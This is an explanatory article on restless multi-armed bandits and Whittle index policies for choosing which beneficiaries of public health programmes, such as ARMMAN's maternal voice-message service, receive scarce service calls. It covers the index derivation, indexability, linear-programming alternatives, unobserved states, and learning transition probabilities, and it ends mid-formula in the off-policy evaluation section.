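# Restless bandits in public health programmes: allocating limited contacts and choosing the reward

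## What problem do these models solve, and what is a restless bandit?

Restless bandits are mathematical models for dividing a limited number of actions among many processes that keep changing whether or not anyone acts on them. Health programmes use them to choose which enrolled people to phone, visit or monitor in a given week. One example is mMitra, a free service from the Indian non-profit ARMMAN that sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. *Missed calls, Automated Calls and Health Support* (Nishtala, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2020) describes a series of 141 messages, each one to two minutes long, that runs from pregnancy until twelve months after the birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within the first three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues,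 2026).

ARMMAN's health workers can phone a woman to encourage her to keep listening and sort out practical problems, but they can make only a limited number of these live service calls. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with ARMMAN in which staff could make about 225 calls a week to a group of 7,668 beneficiaries (people enrolled in the programme). At the start, 4,097 of them were not listening. Phoning each of those women once would have taken about eighteen weeks, and in that time some would have started listening again without a call, while others who had been listening would have stopped.

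### Why a list of high-risk people is not enough

ARMMAN and its research partners first tried predicting which women would drop out and phoning them. Nishtala and colleagues trained neural networks on the records of more than 300,000 women. One task was to predict from a woman's first two months of calls whether, over the following months, she would listen for at least 30 seconds to fewer than half of the calls she answered. The best model was right 76% of the time. But by that definition 35,520 of the 85,076 women in the data were at high risk, so even a perfect prediction would have produced a list far too long to phone.

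A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but the list would still reflect only one point in time. A woman's listening and the value of phoning her change from week to week. Staff also get a new batch of calls every Monday and have to decide again whom to phone. Mate and colleagues say they moved from one-shot prediction to a restless bandit only after several rounds of design with ARMMAN.

A deeper problem with risk lists is that a person at high risk may not be someone a call would help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined this using data from five randomised trials, on subjects including grants to poor families in India, job training, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk did benefit more on average, but benefit varied a great deal in ways that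 risk did not explain. Choosing people by their estimated benefit did substantially better than choosing them by risk, even for a planner who gave extra weight to the worse-off. Benefit therefore looks like the right target, but the result holds only where the estimates are good. Sharma and Wilder simulated good estimates by giving their model part of the outcomes in advance, and most of the trials had not recorded enough information to produce estimates that good.

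*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a study of unemployment insurance in which the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much a service helped the claimant. It adds that a programme may still have strong moral reasons to put those at highest risk first. Estimates of benefit cannot settle that choice, because it depends on a judgement about whose gains matter more.

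### One beneficiary, then thousands

A restless bandit starts from a small model of each beneficiary. Her *state* is what the model records about her in a given week. In mMitra, she is either engaged, meaning she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week, or not engaged. The *action* is either to make her a service call or not.

The model can be drawn as two circles, one for each state, with two arrows leaving each circle, one to the other circle and one looping back. Each arrow has a *transition probability*, the chance that she takes that route by next week, and the probabilities on the two arrows leaving a circle add up to 1. One diagram describes a week with a call and another describes a week without. Four probabilities determine both diagrams: her chance of being engaged next week from each of the two states, with and without a call.

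The *reward function* gives each state a number. ARMMAN's default, which is the same for every beneficiary, is 1 for a week in which she is engaged and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later weeks count for less. With γ = 0.9, an engaged week ten weeks from now counts about 0.35 times as much as one today. The *budget*, K, is the number of beneficiaries staff can contact in one week. A *policy* is a rule for choosing whom to phone, given everyone's current state.

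With N beneficiaries, the planner looks for the policy π that makes the expected discounted total as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(s_{i,t})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,t} \le K \ \text{ in every week } t.$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the state of beneficiary i in week t, $R_i$ is her reward function, and $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if staff phone her that week and 0 if they do not. The constraint links the decisions about different beneficiaries. Without it, staff would phone everyone whom a call could help.

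An invented example shows what the four numbers do. Three women are all not engaged this week, and staff can phone one of them, once, and never again. Let p be a woman's chance of coming back next week without a call, p′ her chance with one, and q her chance of staying engaged from one week to the next without a call. The call adds p′ − p to her chance of being engaged next week. Being engaged next week also makes the weeks after it more likely to be engaged ones, and that advantage shrinks by a factor of q − p each week. Summing the discounted weeks, one call is worth γ(p′ − p) / (1 − γ(q − p)) engaged weeks. With γ = 0.9:

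| Woman | Returns without a call (p) | Returns with a call (p′) | Stays engaged without a call (q) | Engaged weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

A risk list ranks C first, but a call helps B most, because she responds to it and tends to keep listening once she is back. A and C gain equally in the first week, but C's gain lasts longer because A would probably have returned without a call. Mate and colleagues describe women like A as "self-correcting", and women whose chance of returning without a call is below 0.2 as "non-recoverable". B and C are both non-recoverable, as were 48% of the women in the trial.

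The real problem is harder than the one in the table because staff may phone the same woman again later, and each call to one woman leaves one fewer for the others.

### Ordinary and restless bandits

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of these machines and picks one to play at each step. Each machine is called an *arm*, and papers on health programmes still use that word for a beneficiary. The ordinary problem is manageable because it assumes that a machine's state changes only when the gambler plays it (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). The mathematicians Gittins and Jones showed that under this assumption, with discounted rewards and known probabilities, the gambler can calculate a score for each machine from that machine's characteristics alone, and always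 playing the machine with the highest score is optimal.

With 225 calls a week among 7,668 mothers, about 97% go without a call each week, but their listening still changes. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that unchosen arms stay frozen and also let the planner choose several arms at a time. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, describe the resulting problem as one in which each project's state evolves whether or not it receives effort. The ordinary bandit is a special case, in which unchosen arms never change state and earn nothing.

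Whittle required the planner to choose exactly K arms at each step, whereas health programmes usually require at most K. The two constraints are nearly equivalent if a call never makes anyone worse off.

The restless bandit problem described above treats the transition probabilities as known, whereas bandit problems in machine learning usually involve a gambler who learns the odds by playing. A real programme has to estimate the transition probabilities from its records, which is a separate problem.

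### Why nobody computes the best policy exactly

The textbook method is to list every situation that could arise and find the best action in each by working out what each action leads to. One woman can be in either of two states, but the best use of a call depends on the states of everyone who might receive it, so with N women there are 2^N joint states to consider. Twenty women give more than a million. For the 7,668 women in the group that Mate and colleagues studied, the number of joint states has more than 2,300 digits, and in each one there are over 10^400 ways to choose 225 women to phone.

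A cleverer method might avoid the list, but it would probably still need too much computation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Their proof works even when nothing is random, with one fixed rule moving the chosen arm and another moving all the rest. The difficulty therefore comes from planning a scarce resource over time across processes that keep changing even when not chosen, rather than from uncertainty about people.

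The theorem shows that a fast exact method would also give fast solutions to a vast class of other problems. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, though the theorem does not strictly rule one out. The theorem also concerns only the worst case, so it does not rule out approximations that do well on the cases a health programme faces. Programmes therefore use approximations, most often the Whittle index, a priority score that staff can compute for each beneficiary separately.

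### What a programme accepts when it uses the model

The model buys its simplicity with assumptions, and a health programme should know which ones it is taking on.

The model assumes that beneficiaries do not influence one another, so each woman's next state depends only on her own state and on whether staff phone her. This is false for infectious disease, where one person's vaccination changes the risk that others face. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and Wang, 2025) presents a version in which a change in one person can spread along the links of a network. In the paper's simulations, it outperformed methods that ignore the links, including the Whittle index. The assumption is more reasonable for voice messages, though a mother who passes on what she hears to her sister also violates it.

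The standard model assumes that the current state is enough to predict the next one, which is called the *Markov property*. Under this assumption, two women who are both not engaged this week, and who have the same transition probabilities, have the same prospects, even if one stopped listening yesterday and the other months ago. Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, tested the assumption on ARMMAN's records. They measured fit by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the women's actual histories. Using two weeks of history instead of the standard one improved the fit by about 10%, and using seven weeks improved it by up to 23%. Some improvement is automatic, because a model with more history has more numbers to adjust, but one additional week adds only a handful of them, too few to explain a 10% improvement, so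 the assumption is noticeably wrong for these women.

One repair is to put more information into the state. ARMMAN wanted no woman to receive a second service call too soon after the first, so Mate and colleagues added "sleeping" states for women whom staff had recently phoned. A state could also record the last several weeks of listening, or the severity of an illness. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) argues for more than two states because two cannot represent levels of severity. More states require more data. Recording whether a woman engaged in each of seven weeks gives 128 possible histories instead of two states, even without including past calls, and the programme needs transition probabilities for all of them. Few women receive more than one or two calls, so most of the probabilities for what happens after a call would be estimated from almost no data.

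These models also assume that a contact takes up one slot for one period, after which the slot is free again. This fits a phone call but not a course of treatment that occupies a place for months. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) points out that, with such treatments, treating someone now leaves less capacity later.

In the standard model, the total reward is the sum of the individual rewards. *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Raman, Shi and Fang, 2024) gives a case where this fails, a food rescue service that notifies many volunteers about a delivery but needs only one of them to make it. In a health programme, using the sum is also a moral choice, because the default reward values ten engaged weeks for one woman the same as one engaged week for each of ten women, ignoring discounting.

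All but the last of these assumptions can be tested in some way against records, but the reward function cannot. It is an input, and the calculation will find a good policy for whatever rewards someone chooses. Staff can use ARMMAN's listening records to find errors in the transition probabilities, but not to establish that 30 seconds of listening improves anyone's health or that a week of listening should count the same for every woman. Suppose the programme decided that an engaged week for woman C in the table was worth four times an engaged week for woman B, perhaps because C is much poorer. The call to C would then be worth 1.11 against 0.96 for B, and staff would phone C even though no transition probability had changed.

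## How does the model decide whom to contact this week?

Each week, staff phone the K women with the highest priority scores, called Whittle indices. Whittle derived this score by solving an easier problem, which replaces the weekly limit on calls with a penalty for each call.

### Replacing the budget with a price

Whittle loosened the weekly limit by letting the planner make more than K calls in some weeks and fewer in others, provided that the average came to K. He worked with averages over an infinitely long run. With discounted rewards, the looser limit is

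$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{i,t}\right]\le \frac{K}{1-\gamma},$$

where the right-hand side is the discounted total of K calls a week for ever. Every policy that respects the weekly limit also respects the looser one. The best total under the looser limit is therefore at least as high as anything the programme can really achieve, and researchers use it as a ceiling against which to measure practical policies.

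A planner can enforce an average with a price. Suppose the planner receives an imaginary payment, λ, for each woman whom staff do not phone in a given week. If the payment is zero, the planner phones everyone whom a call could help, and if it is very high the planner phones nobody. At some payment in between, the planner chooses to make K calls a week on average. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is then

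$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(R_i(s_{i,t})+\lambda\,(1-a_{i,t})\Big)\right].$$

No term in this sum involves more than one woman, so the planner can consider each woman separately. For the group in the ARMMAN trial, that means solving 7,668 small problems with two states each, instead of one problem with 2^7,668 states. The payment represents the value of using a call on somebody else.

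A woman's Whittle index in a given state is the payment for not phoning her that would make phoning and not phoning equally good. The larger the payment needed to make the planner give up the call, the more valuable the call is. At any common payment λ, the best plan for the looser problem is to phone every woman whose index is above λ. The number of such women varies from week to week, but staff can make only a fixed number of calls, K. Whittle therefore proposed ignoring the common payment and phoning the K women with the highest indices. If the budget is an upper limit, a programme can also leave calls unused when the remaining indices are negative. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, 2026) uses this version of the rule.

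One person's index does not depend on anyone else, so the work of computing the indices grows only in proportion to the number of people, as *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) points out. The number of joint states, by contrast, would square if enrolment doubled. Mate and colleagues reduced the work further by sorting women into 40 groups with shared probabilities. They computed just 80 scores once, one for each group in each state, and looked them up every week.

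### The formula for two states

The index has a short formula when a woman can only be engaged or not engaged. Let $a_0$ be her chance of being engaged next week without a call if she is not engaged now, and $a_1$ her chance if she is engaged now. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the same chances with a call. These are all probabilities, unlike $a_{i,t}$ above, which records whether staff phone. Let $r$ be the reward for an engaged week minus the reward for a week that is not engaged. Under ARMMAN's default, $r = 1$.

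Write V(1) for the best discounted total that the planner can expect from now on if she is engaged, payments included, and V(0) for the same total if she is not. The difference, D = V(1) − V(0), is how much better it is to have her engaged. If she is in state s, a call raises her chance of being engaged next week by $b_s - a_s$, which is worth $\gamma(b_s-a_s)D$ today. Not calling brings in λ. The two actions are equally good when

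$$\lambda=\gamma\,(b_s-a_s)\,D.$$

To find D, suppose that she is not engaged and that λ makes the two actions equal. Suppose also that r is positive and that a call adds no more to her chances when she is engaged than when she is not, so that $b_1-a_1\le b_0-a_0$. Then not calling is also good enough when she is engaged, and the planner loses nothing by never calling her at all. Taking the reward for a week that is not engaged as zero, this gives

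$$V(1)=r+\lambda+\gamma\,[V(0)+a_1D],\qquad V(0)=\lambda+\gamma\,[V(0)+a_0D].$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes λ, because the planner collects it in both states. What remains is $D=r+\gamma(a_1-a_0)D$, so $D=r/(1-\gamma(a_1-a_0))$. Putting this into the condition for equality gives the index of a woman who is not engaged:

$$W(0)=\frac{\gamma\,(b_0-a_0)\,r}{1-\gamma\,(a_1-a_0)}.$$

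The numerator is the discounted gain next week. The denominator accounts for how long the gain lasts. If being engaged this week makes a woman much more likely to be engaged next week, $a_1-a_0$ is large, so the denominator is small and the index is high.

This is the same expression used in the earlier table to calculate the engaged weeks gained from a single call. At the subsidy that defines this index, the planner has no reason to phone her again, so the index equals the value of one call with no later calls.

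For a woman who is engaged, the break-even payment is lower. At that lower payment the planner would phone her again whenever she stopped listening, so the chances with a call go into the denominator:

$$W(1)=\frac{\gamma\,(b_1-a_1)\,r}{1-\gamma\,(b_1-b_0)}.$$

If calls help engaged women more than women who have stopped, the two denominators change places.

### Why next week's gain is a poor guide

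A simpler rule, known as a *myopic* or one-step rule, would phone the women whose chance of being engaged next week would rise most with a call. The table compares it with the Whittle index for three new invented women, again called A, B and C, with γ = 0.9 and r = 1.

| Woman | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | Gain next week if not engaged | Index if not engaged | Index if engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
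| A, responsive | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.973 | 0.066 |
| B, hard to reach | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.034 |
| C, recovers unaided | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.040 |

Suppose none of them is engaged and staff can make two calls. Under the one-step rule, staff call A and C, because a call raises C's chance twice as much as B's. Under the Whittle index, they call A and B.

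A call makes C 30 percentage points more likely to be engaged next week, but the gain falls to 3 points the week after and 0.3 points the week after that, because she would probably have come back anyway. A call to B adds only 15 points next week, but she would probably have stayed away without it, so the gain fades slowly, to about 10 points, then 6, then 4. B's total discounted gain overtakes C's in the fifth week.

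The ranking also changes as the women's states change. If A is listening again next week, her index falls from 0.973 to 0.066, and the two calls go to B and C if they are still not engaged. This week, B ranks only slightly above C. If B's chance of returning after a call were 0.18 instead of 0.20, her index would be 0.282 and C would rank above her, so a small error in an estimated probability can change who receives a call.

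Mate and colleagues simulated groups that mixed self-correcting and non-recoverable women in varying proportions, running each simulation for 40 weeks and averaging over 30 runs. The one-step rule did worse than choosing women at random, while the Whittle index performed well throughout. A rule can do worse than random choice here if it keeps calling women who would return anyway, because random choice reaches at least some of the others.

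Mate and colleagues call this an adversarial example, meaning one designed to expose the weakness of the one-step rule. It shows that the rule can fail badly, but not how much a typical programme would lose by using it. The loss would be small if everyone's engagement lasted about equally long, because the denominators would be similar and the two rules would rank people in nearly the same order.

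### When the index exists

The definition of the index assumes that the planner switches from calling to not calling at a single payment. Whittle called a person *indexable* if, as the payment rises, the set of states in which not calling is best grows from no states to all of them without ever losing a state.

This can fail because a call today may prevent several later calls, and avoiding those calls is worth more when the payment is higher. In an invented example, a patient needs no further contact if staff phone him this week. If they leave him alone, he has a slightly better week, worth 1, but then needs a call in each of the next three weeks to avoid a very large loss. Ignoring discounting, leaving him alone gains 1 but requires two extra calls. If the planner gives up a payment of 0.3 with each call, the extra calls forfeit 0.6, so leaving him alone is better. If the payment is 1,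 they forfeit 2, so phoning is better. At an enormous payment, the planner would accept the loss and never phone him. Leaving him alone is therefore right at a low payment, wrong at a middling one and right again at a very high one, so no single number can serve as his index.

This cannot happen in the basic two-state model when the planner can see the state. Solving the equations for each possible combination of best actions shows that the advantage of not calling always increases with the payment, so every woman has an index in both states.

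With more states there is no such guarantee. Niño-Mora quotes Whittle's remark that he would very much like simple sufficient conditions but knew of none, and Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, still described the question as "somewhat mysterious". Some conditions are now easy to check. One, from *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (2020), is that a contact leaves a person with the same prospects whatever state they were in before. Another is a discount factor below 0.5. Calls in every future week would then count for less in total than one call now, so avoiding later calls, as in the invented example, could never justify a call now. But a week ten weeks away would count for less than a thousandth as much as the present one, so this condition is of little use to a health programme.

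If a programme's model meets none of the simple conditions, the programme can run an algorithm that checks indexability and computes the index together for each kind of person. The usual algorithms take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of states a person can be in, and *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* gives one whose number of steps grows more slowly. Both are easily fast enough for the models that health programmes use.

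### How close it comes to the best policy

Phoning the K people with the highest indices is not always the best policy, even when every index exists. The indices come from a solution that would make more calls in some weeks and fewer in others, which the programme cannot do. Whittle conjectured that the loss per person from this policy would shrink to zero as the programme grew, if the number of calls grew in proportion.

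Weber and Weiss showed that this is true under the further condition that the share of people in each state settles at the same value from every starting point. In a large population, these shares follow an almost fixed path because chance variations between individuals mostly cancel out. Suppose every woman is like A in the table and staff can phone 10% of them each week, choosing only women who are not engaged. If a share e is engaged this week, the expected share next week is 0.14 + 0.7e. The share approaches 47% whether the programme starts with few or most women engaged, compared with 33% if staff make no calls. When the condition holds, the index policy's average reward per person approaches the ceiling from the looser problem as the population grows, so no policy can do better in the limit.

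The shares of people in each state may instead keep cycling without settling. Weber and Weiss had observed that this cannot happen with two states, and in *Addendum to On an index policy for restless bandits* they ruled it out for three. They found a counterexample with four states. In Weber's version of it, the index policy earns 9.9993 per person, against an upper bound of 10. Weber and Weiss's numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses tiny.

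The asymptotic optimality result gives no guarantee for a clinic with twenty patients. Weber and Weiss also assumed a population of identical people, while real programmes enrol people who differ. Whittle's conjecture allowed for a fixed number of types in fixed proportions, which roughly describes a programme that sorts its beneficiaries into 40 groups. In the ARMMAN trial, that meant about 190 women per group. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are correct. If they are wrong, an index policy that is close to optimal in the model may not be close to optimal in the real programme.

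In addition to relying on the theorem, a programme can simulate the index policy with its own numbers and compare the result with the ceiling. The gap is an upper bound on what the programme, at its actual size, loses by using the index policy instead of the best policy. This comparison cannot detect errors in the model.

### Policies from linear programming

Other methods start from the same looser problem but do not need an index. They use a *linear program*, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Computers solve these quickly even with thousands of variables. For identical people and long-run average rewards, let $z_x^a$ be the share of person-weeks spent in state x with action a, where a = 1 means a call. The linear program is

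$$\max_{z\ge 0}\ \sum_{x,a} r(x,a)\,z_x^a\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x,a}z_x^a=1,\quad \sum_a z_x^a=\sum_{y,a}z_y^a\,P(x\mid y,a)\ \text{for every } x,\quad \sum_x z_x^1=\frac{K}{N}.$$

The first constraint requires the shares to add up to 1. The second requires that as many people enter each state as leave it, and the last that staff phone a fraction K/N of people on average. For the population of women like A, the solution is never to phone an engaged woman and to phone about 19% of the others each week. With several states, the solution identifies those in which staff should always, never or sometimes call. A policy must then turn these averages into a choice of K people each week.

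*Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (2025) traces how researchers removed Whittle's conditions one at a time. In 2016 Verloop proposed ranking states by the solution of the linear program, which removed the need for indexability but still required the shares to settle. Hong and colleagues removed that requirement in 2023 and 2024. Their loss per person shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so a programme four times as large has at most about half the loss per person. Under stronger conditions the loss can shrink exponentially. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) describes a family of policies with this property for problems with several kinds of action, such as a text message, a call or a visit.

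Differences between people are harder to handle, because the usual proofs rely on there being many people of each type. According to *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the Verloop approach does not cover populations in which the number of types grows as fast as the number of people. That paper proves that another policy is near-optimal even when every person has different probabilities. The policy solves a new linear program at every step, looking a limited number of steps ahead.

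These methods matter most to programmes that do not fit Whittle's set-up. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), for example, covers programmes that can contact each person only once. The ordinary index suits these programmes poorly because its calculation can include later calls that they cannot make. The paper instead uses a linear program to derive a score that exists whether or not people are indexable. More elaborate methods have little to add in a programme with two visible states and repeat calls, because the Whittle index already comes close to the upper limit on performance.

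### When a contact is the only way to learn someone's state

ARMMAN's automated system records whether each woman listened, so the planner knows everyone's state every week. Many programmes have no such record. For example, a health worker who supports people with tuberculosis may learn whether a patient is still taking the medicine only by phoning or visiting. A contact then both helps the patient and provides information, and the planner must decide whom to contact without knowing most patients' states.

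The planner can replace the unknown state with a *belief*, the probability that the patient is in the good state given everything seen so far. If the belief is x this week and nobody contacts the patient, next week's belief is

$$x' = a_0 + (a_1-a_0)\,x.$$

If a health worker phones a patient with woman A's probabilities and finds that the patient is taking the medicine, the belief for the following week is 0.85. Without further contact, it falls to 0.70, then 0.59, then 0.51. If the worker finds that the patient has stopped, the belief starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.39. Both sequences approach 0.33, so the result of the last contact gradually becomes less informative. The belief depends only on what the worker last found and how long ago, so the planner has a manageable list of possible beliefs for each patient.

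*Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (2020), whose first author also led the ARMMAN trial, named these models *collapsing bandits* because a contact collapses the uncertainty about the patient's state. The planner can apply Whittle's method to beliefs instead of states, finding the payment at which contacting and not contacting are equally good. Proving that such an index exists is difficult, but the paper does so under conditions that make a *threshold policy* best for each patient. In the most natural threshold policy, the worker contacts the patient once the belief has fallen below a cut-off. Knowing that the best policy has this form also makes the index much faster to compute. In tests that included data on adherence to tuberculosis medicine, the method performed about as well as earlier ones and ran roughly a thousand times faster.

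Niño-Mora and Pellitero García removed the need for special conditions by studying a simpler kind of contact. In their model, a contact always restores adherence at once, and the patient may then lapse with probability p in each period. A patient who has stopped may also resume without help, with probability q. The model requires only that 1 − p is greater than q, meaning that a patient is more likely to be adherent after a contact than to recover unaided. They proved that patients are indexable, and found an explicit formula for the index, for every such p and q and every discount factor.

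In their proof, the index is the extra reward from contacting a patient now instead of waiting, divided by the extra discounted number of contacts over the patient's whole future. They show that a contact now always increases the total number of contacts, which rules out the earlier example, where one call saved three. They also show that the index rises steadily with the probability that the patient has stopped. The proof assumes that contact always works, whereas in the three-woman example a call gives A only an even chance of being engaged the next week.

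If two patients are equally likely to have stopped, the one more prone to lapse has the same or a lower index, because the benefit of contact does not last as long. A higher chance of unaided recovery lowers the index when a patient has very probably stopped, since waiting may work just as well. It can raise the index when the probability that the patient has stopped is intermediate.

Niño-Mora and Pellitero García compared policies on 1,560 simulated cases, with 100 to 1,000 patients and capacity to contact 5%, 10% or 20% of them each period. The table gives the average shortfall from the ceiling.

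| Simulated population | Whittle index | One-step rule | Each patient in turn | No contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of patient | 0.4% | 10.1% | 3.6% | 61.6% |
| Three types | 0.4% | 12.2% | 5.2% | 63.8% |
| Individual variation around three types | 0.4% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 58.5% |

The one-step rule did worse than going through the list in order. When every patient's adherence has the same reward, the rule picks whoever is most likely to have stopped, which makes it a risk list that staff update every period. It keeps returning to patients who soon lapse again. In one simulated population, some patients had a 5% chance of lapsing in each period and others had a 35% chance, and both groups had a 1% chance of recovering unaided. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a patient known to have stopped has a Whittle index of 14.4 in the steadier group and 2.7 in the other, while the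 one-step rule gives both the same score. The one-step rule did worst in this population, where it got about a third less reward than the Whittle index.

The advantage was largest when contacts were scarce. In the populations with two types, the Whittle index earned 19% more than the one-step rule when staff could contact 5% of patients, and 5% more when they could contact 20%. These figures probably overstate the index's advantage. The simulated patients behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the planner knew their probabilities. The study also deliberately used populations in which few patients recover without help, where the choice of whom to contact matters most.

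Two states may also be too few for a disease with several levels of severity. With more states, the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state, and "below a cut-off" no longer has an obvious meaning. Krishna, Meshram and Kaza (2026), in *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, give conditions under which a form of threshold policy is still best, using wildlife monitoring as their example. This is a step towards proving indexability but does not establish it. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* notes that an explicit formula for the score is generally hard to obtain even when patients are indexable, so a programme with three hidden states would usually have to compute its scores numerically.

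## How does a programme learn how people will respond to a contact?

A woman's Whittle index depends on four probabilities. Two describe weeks without a service call, and ARMMAN has records of many such weeks. The other two describe what happens after a call, for which it has few records. Danassis and colleagues note that a beneficiary typically receives at most one service call in three months. Each call gives one observation of whether she listened the following week, and estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 such observations. The numerator of the index is the difference a call makes, so the index depends most on the probabilities that are least certain.

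### Borrowing from earlier beneficiaries

Programmes get round this by pooling the records of many women. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, used a pilot that ARMMAN began in October 2020. Staff tried to phone 1,627 women whom a model had flagged as likely to listen little, and did not phone 1,663 similar women. Afterwards, 37.6% of the first group and 23.3% of the second listened for more than 30 seconds to over half of the automated calls they answered. Staff calls therefore help on average, but allocating them with a restless bandit also requires estimates of which women they help most.

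Nishtala and colleagues grouped women with similar registration details and early listening, pooled each group's records, and merged groups that behaved alike. They then compared the 100 highest-ranked women in each half of the pilot, using only women held back from the fitting. Of these, 33.8% listened well after a call and 19.9% did so without one, a gap of about 14 percentage points. The gap between the two full halves was also about 14 points, so the check provides no evidence that the index found women who gain more than average, though with only 100 women on each side it is too noisy to rule that out. The paper warns that a full evaluation would need a new study.

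For the 2021 trial, Mate and colleagues compared four ways of grouping 4,238 women who enrolled between May and July 2020. Three used registration details such as age, income and language, and two of these also used listening records. The fourth grouped women only by their transition probabilities in weeks without a call. Newcomers have no listening record, so the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a newcomer's group from her registration details. With 40 groups, the fourth method had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.222 to 0.228 for the others, and Mate and colleagues chose it.

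That comparison is biased towards the fourth method, which forms its clusters by making the measured error small. The error is the distance between a woman's own probabilities without calls and those of her cluster. It was calculated on the same 4,238 women, so it does not show how well the forest assigns new women to clusters. Because it also leaves out the effect of calls, it cannot test the method's assumption that women who behave alike without calls also respond alike to calls.

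Using more clusters reduces the error but leaves fewer observed calls in each. Even with 40 clusters, averaging 106 women each, a few lacked data on what happens after a call, so Mate and colleagues filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. In the trial's first week, the bandit chose women from only four clusters, so a few estimated call effects determined the whole list.

Choosing the clusters with the highest estimates also tends to favour those whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose women in all 40 clusters had the same 30% chance of returning after a call, and the programme had observed 25 calls in each cluster. The highest observed return rate in any cluster would be about 50% by chance alone.

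### Fitting the probabilities or fitting the decision

Later work with ARMMAN replaced the clusters with a neural network that predicts all four probabilities from a woman's registration details. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, compared two ways of training it. In *two-stage learning*, the network's weights, w, are those that make the recorded histories most probable. Training minimises

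$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_{w,i}(s_{i,t+1}\mid s_{i,t},a_{i,t}),$$

where $P_{w,i}$ is the network's prediction for woman i. The second stage computes the indices from the finished predictions.

This loss weights every recorded week equally, and at the 2021 trial's rate of calling, about 97% of those weeks pass without a call. It also treats errors that change the ranking and errors that don't alike. In the earlier comparison of the Whittle index with the one-step rule, an error of 0.02 in B's chance of returning after a call was enough to change the order of the three women, but overestimating that chance by 0.05 for all three would leave their order the same.

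*Decision-focused learning* trains the same network to maximise $\hat V$, an estimate of the total reward that the resulting policy would earn. The computer repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises $\hat V$, which it finds with the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\hat V}{dw}=\frac{d\hat V}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{dw}.$$

The factors, from right to left, describe how the weights affect the predicted probabilities P, how P affects the indices W, how W affects the policy π, and how π affects the estimated reward.

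Two of these links needed new work. The first was the rule of phoning the K women with the highest indices. A small change in an index usually leaves the choice of women the same, but sometimes it swaps one woman for another. During training, Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with a smooth version, in which each woman's probability of a call rises gradually with her index. The second was the calculation of the index, which software usually finds by searching for the break-even payment. A search has no derivative, but at the break-even payment the index and the values of the states solve a set of linear equations that contain the transition probabilities. Calculus then gives the change in the solution when those probabilities change.

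In the two-state formula for W(0), an error of 0.01 in the chance of returning after a call changes A's index by 0.024 but C's by only 0.010, because A's engagement lasts longer. Unlike the likelihood loss, decision-focused learning accounts for this difference.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has tried

The estimate $\hat V$ has to come from records made under a different policy. Computing it is called *off-policy evaluation*. Wang and colleagues used the trial's round-robin group, in which staff phoned women in order of enrolment, and treated that order as random. They split the group into sets of 639 women with 18 calls a week. Each week's reward for a woman then counts in proportion to a weight,

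$$\rho_{i,t}=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,u}\mid s_u)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,u}\mid s_u)},$$

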